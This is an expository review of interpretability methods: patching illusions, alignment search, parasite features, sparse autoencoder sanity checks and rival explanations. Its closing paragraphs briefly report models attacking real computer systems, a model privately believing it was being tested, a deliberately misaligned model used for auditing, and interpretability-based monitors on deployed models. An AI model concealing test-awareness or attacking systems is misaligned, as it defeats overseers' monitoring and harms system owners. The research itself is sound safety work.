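| The part of it that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction nearly halved the model's preference for the right name, but most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that the output matrix ignores. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when restricted to the part that the later heads read, so Makelov and colleagues regard it as a real representation of name position.

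Makelov and colleagues found the same failure with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a direction in an MLP could make the model complete a prompt about one landmark with another's location, but patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP's output weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They showed that in layers 20 to 35 a ROME edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along one direction, and that this intervention fails if they remove the part of the direction that the network ignores. A successful edit therefore does not show where a network stores a fact.

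### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They point out that a layer's activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so a genuine representation will often lie partly in those directions. A test that removes that part could therefore reject a genuine representation.

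Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with activations (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. Wu and colleagues patched from x = 5 into x = 1 along only the part of this neuron's direction that the output weights read, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5. But they did not rescale that part to length one, as the patching formula requires. After rescaling, it is (0, 0.89, 0.45) and the output is 5, so the third neuron passes the test. The output weights read the same single direction when patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which Makelov and colleagues call illusory in this network, so that direction also passes and the test cannot distinguish the two here. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions' roles. Their argument depends on real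 models, where attention heads and MLPs are separate parts.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction is a meaningful finding, since intervening on it flipped only 4.2% of answers. They note that the preference score can fall by half without changing an answer, such as when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a single component rarely decides the answer, and that three such components together would flip it. Wu and colleagues' objection is stronger for factual recall, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and may have learned only to return the other prompt's answer.

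The two groups largely agree about where the model stores the position signal. In Wu and colleagues' own search, intervening on a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 flipped 70% of answers, while intervening on one in the MLP flipped 4%. Whatever one calls the MLP direction, judging it only by its effect on the preference score would have been misleading.

### Searching for a variable

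Both groups found their directions with distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be using, then searches for a subspace that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables.

Suppose the task is to answer "yes" if "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm computes the two comparisons separately and then checks whether they agree. Suppose one input has a = b and c ≠ d, so the answer is "no", and a second input has a ≠ b. If the algorithm runs on the first input but uses the second input's result for the first comparison, both comparisons are false and the answer becomes "yes". A network that uses this algorithm should also switch to "yes"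 on the first input when researchers patch the subspace that stores the first comparison with its value from the second input.

To find that subspace, the method rotates the activation space and treats the first few new coordinates as the variable. It patches those coordinates between many pairs of inputs and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's, keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers usually score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new patches on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. The researcher chooses the number of coordinates, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

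### If any map is allowed

A rotation can find only variables that lie in flat subspaces. One could use a more flexible map instead, as long as it is reversible, so that researchers can transform an activation, swap some coordinates and transform it back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. Their proof has five premises:

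- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Because every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, the new combination of coordinates usually matches no real input, so the map can send it to any activation that produces the required answer. The map therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the chosen activation into an output.

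The second and third premises may not hold exactly, but experiments showed the same problem. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment on a small MLP. When they used rotations, the match became much worse in the last hidden layer, which suggested that the network no longer stored the comparisons separately there, but flexible maps gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. On the task with two names, flexible maps matched an algorithm perfectly to untrained language models.

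One obvious way to reduce false matches is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. During training, rotation scores tracked the largest language model's actual ability much more closely than flexible maps' scores did, although rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained language model, though small recurrent networks do have them. But allowing only linear maps presupposes that networks store information linearly, so the search cannot test whether they do. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose which maps to allow and recommend deciding case by case. They also report that a flexible map failed on names absent from its training data, so testing on new kinds of input can expose some false matches.

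### Linear maps can fail too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can also give misleading results. They proposed a deliberately absurd rule, that a verb is singular after "man" and plural after "woman", and looked for it in the language model Pythia-1b using a rotation followed by a linear map on two of the new coordinates. Patching one of the two coordinates made the verb's number depend on the subject's gender, because the map had linked a direction that separates men from women to one that changes the verb.

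The arithmetic is the same as in the example with y = h₂, but here the model may use both directions for unrelated purposes, so neither has to be inactive or ignored. The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs separate clearly enough along one direction and the other reliably changes the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

Llama 3.1 8B is a more worrying case because the proposed rule, carrying a 1 from the units to the tens in sums like 27 + 64, was plausible. Using the same kind of map, researchers found a plane in which patching the "carry" changed answers by 10, as the rule predicts. But when they removed this plane from the activations, accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average.

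They also moved activations around the plane and recorded the output. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the network's answer changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement in Pythia, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb. This check doesn't require knowing the true mechanism.

### Activations the network never produces

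A patch can also combine values that never occur together. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a class's activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper also reports shifts away from natural activations in real models for all three common methods it tested, including sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search.

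The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also switch on neurons that are normally off. In one of their toy networks, three ReLU neurons add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. One of the neurons computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is off for every natural activation. To turn class B into class A, Grant and colleagues add the difference between the two classes' averages, which changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The score rises from 0 to 0.5, so the patch succeeds, but the whole increase comes from the neuron that is normally off. Applied to the other class B activation, (0, 0, 1, 1), the patch also succeeds, this time through a neuron that class A really uses. The success rate is the same as if both patches had worked in the normal way.

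One check on a patch is to compare the on/off patterns of later neurons with their patterns on natural inputs. Another is to measure how far the patch moves the activation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and lengths within 10% of theirs. The control, a patch at the next token position, moved the activation by a similar amount but recovered none of the model's stated confidence, whereas the patch at the original position recovered 24.3%.

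The control makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it would not rule out a linked pair of directions like v. The other measures are also too insensitive to rule this out. For example, if an activation has length 100 and a patch adds 5 in a perpendicular direction that never normally varies, the cosine similarity is still about 0.999.

Researchers can also try to prevent the shift. Wurgaft and colleagues steer activations along a curve through averages of natural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to distributed alignment search that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. On artificial data, the penalty cut the distance between patched and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They warn that a smaller shift makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

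### What a successful intervention establishes

When a patch works, later layers respond to the patched direction at the values the researcher inserted. That is enough for steering a model, but it doesn't show that the direction does the same job on ordinary inputs. The case is stronger if removing the direction also damages the behaviour, which didn't happen with the carry plane in Llama. A lack of damage is less informative, since a network with backup components can still produce the behaviour without a part it normally uses.

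How the researcher found the component also matters. A direction trained to make patches succeed can exploit any pathway that works. The weekday plane of Engels and colleagues avoids this problem because it came from general text. Weight pieces trained to survive ablation need harder tests than those used in training, such as the longer adversarial searches that VPD failed.

An intervention can pass all these checks even if the researcher has described the component incorrectly. Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal", but on closer study it split into parts that represented the identities of the two words. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tests whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation, and finds that several different algorithms could match the same network. *Causal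 Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) separates the claim that a small set of attention heads has an effect from claims that the set is unique, as small as possible or correctly interpreted.

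## Random networks, planted answers and rival explanations

An intervention tests one component of one network. Researchers can also test a whole method by running it on a network where they already know what it should find. The simplest case is a network with random weights, because nothing the method finds there can come from training.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Black and colleagues used an untrained network as a control when they measured region boundaries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They then trained autoencoders on the residual streams of the original and the randomised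 models, and sampled 100 units (dictionary entries) from each autoencoder.

A language model described each unit from the text that activated it most. It then saw examples with some words marked and judged from the description whether those words activated the unit. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations about equally well in both versions. As a control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced every incoming word with fresh random noise, and the descriptions did little better than guessing.

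One possible explanation is that a randomised network still receives the same vector each time the word "trainers" appears. If an input is a sum of a few such vectors, x = Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, which has the same strengths z along new directions. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "trainers" in a network that has learned nothing, and a unit that responds to one word is easy to describe.

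Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how many different tokens activated each unit. A unit that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. Units in the randomised models responded to words such as "small" or "tasks", while one in layer 8 of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Training had produced more abstract features, but the average description score did not show the difference.

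The result also varies with the model and the data. The gap between trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. This may be because a single word has meaning on its own, while little about strategy can be inferred from a single chess move. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relayed replies from Adam Karvonen and other researchers, who accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring pipeline.

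If a random network gets a high score, a similar score on a trained network is no evidence of learned computation. The units found in the random network may still be right, since that network does carry word identity from layer to layer.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed, and the encoder learned when to use them. In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the dictionary were trained.

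The table compares these baselines with full training on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The editing test copies the strengths of selected units from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. Autoencoder designs and sparsity levels differ somewhat between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Measure | Fully trained | Random dictionary | Random encoder |
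|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one unit (chance is 0.50) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Concept detection is the least informative of these measures. The test picks the best of 73,728 units for each concept, and with so many candidates, some will match a concept by chance. The other two measures do separate full training from random parts.

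Korznikov and colleagues' main comparison uses a third baseline, in which each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This baseline explained 79% of the variance, and its descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. Its editing score reached 0.78 at one sparsity level. They conclude that current measures are not enough to confirm that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

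The third baseline, however, is much less random than the other two. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37°, so one that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about ±0.02. The result therefore shows that rough directions are enough for high scores, but not that random ones are.

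These baselines are also harder to beat than older ones, because the rest of the autoencoder is trained to compensate for the random part. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that its learned features were consistently easier to describe than those from its baselines, especially in early layers. Beating a random baseline is a minimum requirement, because it shows only that the dictionary reflects something in the activations, which the network may or may not use.

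### Data with known parts

Researchers can also plant an answer and check whether a method recovers it. Pearce and colleagues recovered a hidden rule from a digit classifier in a test of this kind, and Bhalla and colleagues used 48 artificial manifolds in another.

To test sparse autoencoders, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at random strengths. They trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 units and a target of 20 active at once to match the data. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these designs matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The top-k design, which allows exactly 20 active units per input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

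Wrong directions can still reconstruct activations well because there are 3,200 of them in only 100 dimensions. The best-aligned of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of about 1/3 with any given activation, so it accounts for about a ninth of the activation's squared length. Choosing 20 directions one after another, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, leaves (8/9)²⁰, or about 10%, of the squared length unexplained.

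In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. The most common 9% of features in this experiment account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an autoencoder can miss most features and still reconstruct much of the data.

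Measured recovery also depends on the scoring method. One score finds the learned direction most similar to each true feature and averages the similarities. Another pairs each feature with a different direction before averaging. In the earlier two-neuron example, concepts A and B lie 53° apart, and the principal components are their sum and difference. The sum component has a cosine of 0.89 with both concepts, so the nearest-match score is 0.89. Both concepts pass a threshold of 0.8, although neither has a direction of its own. Under one-to-one pairing, one concept is paired with the difference component, with a cosine of 0.45 (ignoring sign), and the average falls to 0.67.

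Neither score depends on which inputs activate a unit. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, therefore also scores whether units are active on the same inputs as the features they match.

### Testing the tests

Chanin used planted features to check the tests that researchers apply to real autoencoders. The artificial data contain 16,384 features, 10,880 of them in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, just as "poodle" implies "dog", and features with the same parent never occur together. Because the true features are known, one can check whether an autoencoder that scores well on the standard tests has found more of them.

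Two widely used tests of autoencoders failed. One trains a classifier on biased text, such as text in which every doctor is male, then removes the units most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. When many units were removed, this test's scores were negatively correlated with true quality. The other removes the units that matter most to a classifier for one category and checks whether classifiers for related categories still work. When either test removed 500 units on a real language model, scores fell as the autoencoder trained, as if training had made it worse.

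The test scores are also noisy. When 50 units were removed in the second of these tests, the average score was 0.094, and two autoencoders would have to differ by about 0.083 to be reliably told apart from a single run of each. The most reliable test measured how well a few units could classify text, using 113 datasets where an older version used 5. Even with this test, it was difficult to separate four variants of the same design. On several other tests, a different variant scored best in each of three training runs. Small reported improvements in autoencoder design may therefore be due to chance.

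### Why recovery may not transfer

A method can do well on planted data because researchers built the data to fit its assumptions. Korznikov and colleagues' activations are sums of a few independent directions, which is what a sparse autoencoder looks for. Korznikov and colleagues also set the top-k autoencoder to the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real network. In a separate toy experiment, Heap and colleagues recovered the planted features almost perfectly, but only within a limited range of sparsity penalties. They could check which range was right only because they knew the planted features.

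Failure on synthetic data may not carry over to real networks either. Korznikov and colleagues expect autoencoders to do even worse on realistic data, because real features are correlated. But real data could be easier if networks represent fewer than 32 features per dimension. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. If this holds for other networks, tests that crowd many features into each dimension pose a problem that autoencoders rarely face.

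Planting a rule in a network's training data, as in the digit classifier, avoids part of this problem because the network learns its own representation of the rule. Researchers then know what the network learned to do, but not necessarily how.

### Whether people can read the parts

Cao and colleagues evaluated their weight pieces with an intruder test, in which a judge tries to pick out the one example that does not activate the piece. The score for GPT-2 small was 0.68. If the judge always succeeds on coherent pieces and guesses on the rest, with a one-in-five chance of being right, about 60% of the pieces were coherent.

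The test needs no written description, so a bad description cannot spoil the result. But it measures only whether the examples resemble one another, so a unit in a random network that responds only to "trainers" would pass easily.

Description tests are stricter in one way, because the judge has to predict new examples from a written summary. The score depends heavily on which non-activating examples the test includes. Suppose a unit responds only to dogs, and the description is "animals". If the test uses 50 texts about dogs and 50 random texts, two of which mention other animals, the description is right on 98 of 100. Texts about cats and horses would have shown that the description is too broad. Testing only on the strongest examples also inflates the score, and the 2023 paper found much lower scores on randomly selected text.

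In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) combine a description test with ablation. They study transformers trained with 98–99% of their weights forced to zero, and ask whether each remaining MLP weight has a short description of when it matters. They set a weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule checks whether the current token is "import" or "from".

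To score a rule, they measure the model's loss with the weight on only at tokens where the rule holds, and then with it on only at the other tokens. Suppose the loss is 2.000 normally and 2.010 without the weight. If the loss is 2.001 in the first test, the tokens where the rule holds recover 90% of the weight's effect. If it is 2.009 in the second, the other tokens recover 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds on at most half of all tokens. A rule that chose half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

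The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column shows the strictest test, which required a reliably high average score over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
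| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract reports that 12 to 31% of the weights in sparse models have a single short description, but that range matches none of these columns. The strictest measure gives 15% and 9.6%, still many times the rate in ordinary models. Repeated testing changed the results most for ordinary models, where most of the apparent successes disappeared.

Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The rates also depend on what the rules can express. For one weight that helps determine when the model closes a quotation, the best rule using only the current token scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use tokens up to eight positions back scored 0.83. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules cannot refer to meaning, so some of the weights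 that failed may have simple descriptions in other terms.

A passing rule predicts when a weight matters, but this doesn't explain what the weight computes. In the Python model, one neuron responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate rules for these weights covered cases such as single digits and two-digit numbers, but a full explanation would also need to show how the neuron combines them and what later layers do with the result.

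### When two runs disagree

Another test is to run a method twice, because the network's own parts should turn up both times. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data often share fewer than half of their features. Korznikov and colleagues found that reconstruction error stops improving early in training, while many directions are still near their random starting points. This may explain the low overlap, since two runs that start in different places would end in different places.

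Two dictionaries can disagree without either being at fault, since they can cover the same curve with different sets of directions. Agreement is also weak evidence that a description is correct, because a method with wrong assumptions can give the same wrong answer every time. Principal component analysis always gives the same answer on the same data, but in the two-neuron example neither component matches a concept.

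### Several explanations that all pass

Stable results would still leave the possibility that a different method gives an equally good but different explanation. A network with two neurons shows how this happens. Let the inputs be 0 or 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | y |
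|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network counts the inputs that are on (h₁), checks whether both are on (h₂), and subtracts twice h₂ from h₁. Another is that it checks whether at least one input is on (h₁ − h₂), checks whether both are on (h₂), and subtracts the second result from the first.

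Both explanations pass patching tests. Suppose we replace the "both" variable for input (1, 0) with its value from (1, 1). In the counting explanation, h₁ stays at 1 and h₂ becomes 1, so the predicted output is 1 − 2 = −1, which matches the network. In the other explanation, h₁ − h₂ must stay at 1, so h₁ rises to 2 and the predicted output is 1 − 1 = 0, which also matches. Every other swap matches too, because each explanation only regroups the formula for y, even though the two differ on whether the network ever computes a count.

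Méloux and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in 2025 in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where several incompatible explanations of one small network passed the same tests. Stricter rules for matching variables to the network can reduce the number of candidates, but the conclusion then depends partly on the choice of rule as well as on the evidence. If each variable must be a single neuron, only the counting explanation survives here. If any linear map is allowed, both explanations survive. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm for the task can be made to fit if there is no limit on the map.

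One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Someone can use either account to correctly predict the small network's output or to force it to a given value. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions into weight components.

This reply works for prediction and editing on the kinds of input that researchers have tested. It works less well on other inputs, because explanations that agree on one set of inputs can disagree on another, as when Sutter and colleagues' flexible map failed on new names. It also gives little support to claims about what a network lacks. For example, h₁ represents the count, but someone who accepts the "at least one" explanation might report that the network has no such representation. A safety check that depends on the absence of some internal variable would need to rule out every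 explanation that includes it.

### Judging a method by what it can do

If researchers cannot single out one explanation, they can still test whether a decomposition is more useful than simpler methods, for example by checking whether it detects a behaviour more reliably than a plain classifier or edits a model with fewer side effects than ordinary fine-tuning. The results so far are mixed. Prompting steered Gemma better than Shafran and colleagues' regions did, but removing background vectors from CLIP raised its accuracy on misleading photographs more than an earlier method did.

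Success at a task doesn't establish how the network works. For example, ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it. Judging methods by their success at tasks can also undervalue those whose benefits lie in later research.

Two of the largest interpretability teams have nevertheless moved towards practical goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team described its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. The Anthropic team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at other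 levels of detail.

Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less about what they are doing. Models have also misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including attacks on real computer systems. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been easier.

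*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such translator, made of two copies of the language model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so the text takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's list of feature strengths. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

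As with a sparse autoencoder, accurate reconstruction does not guarantee faithful descriptions, because nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. They also ran a test with a planted answer, asking AI agents to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translator did better than agents with the comparison tools. Anthropic now uses tools of this kind in monitors that run on its deployed models, although Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
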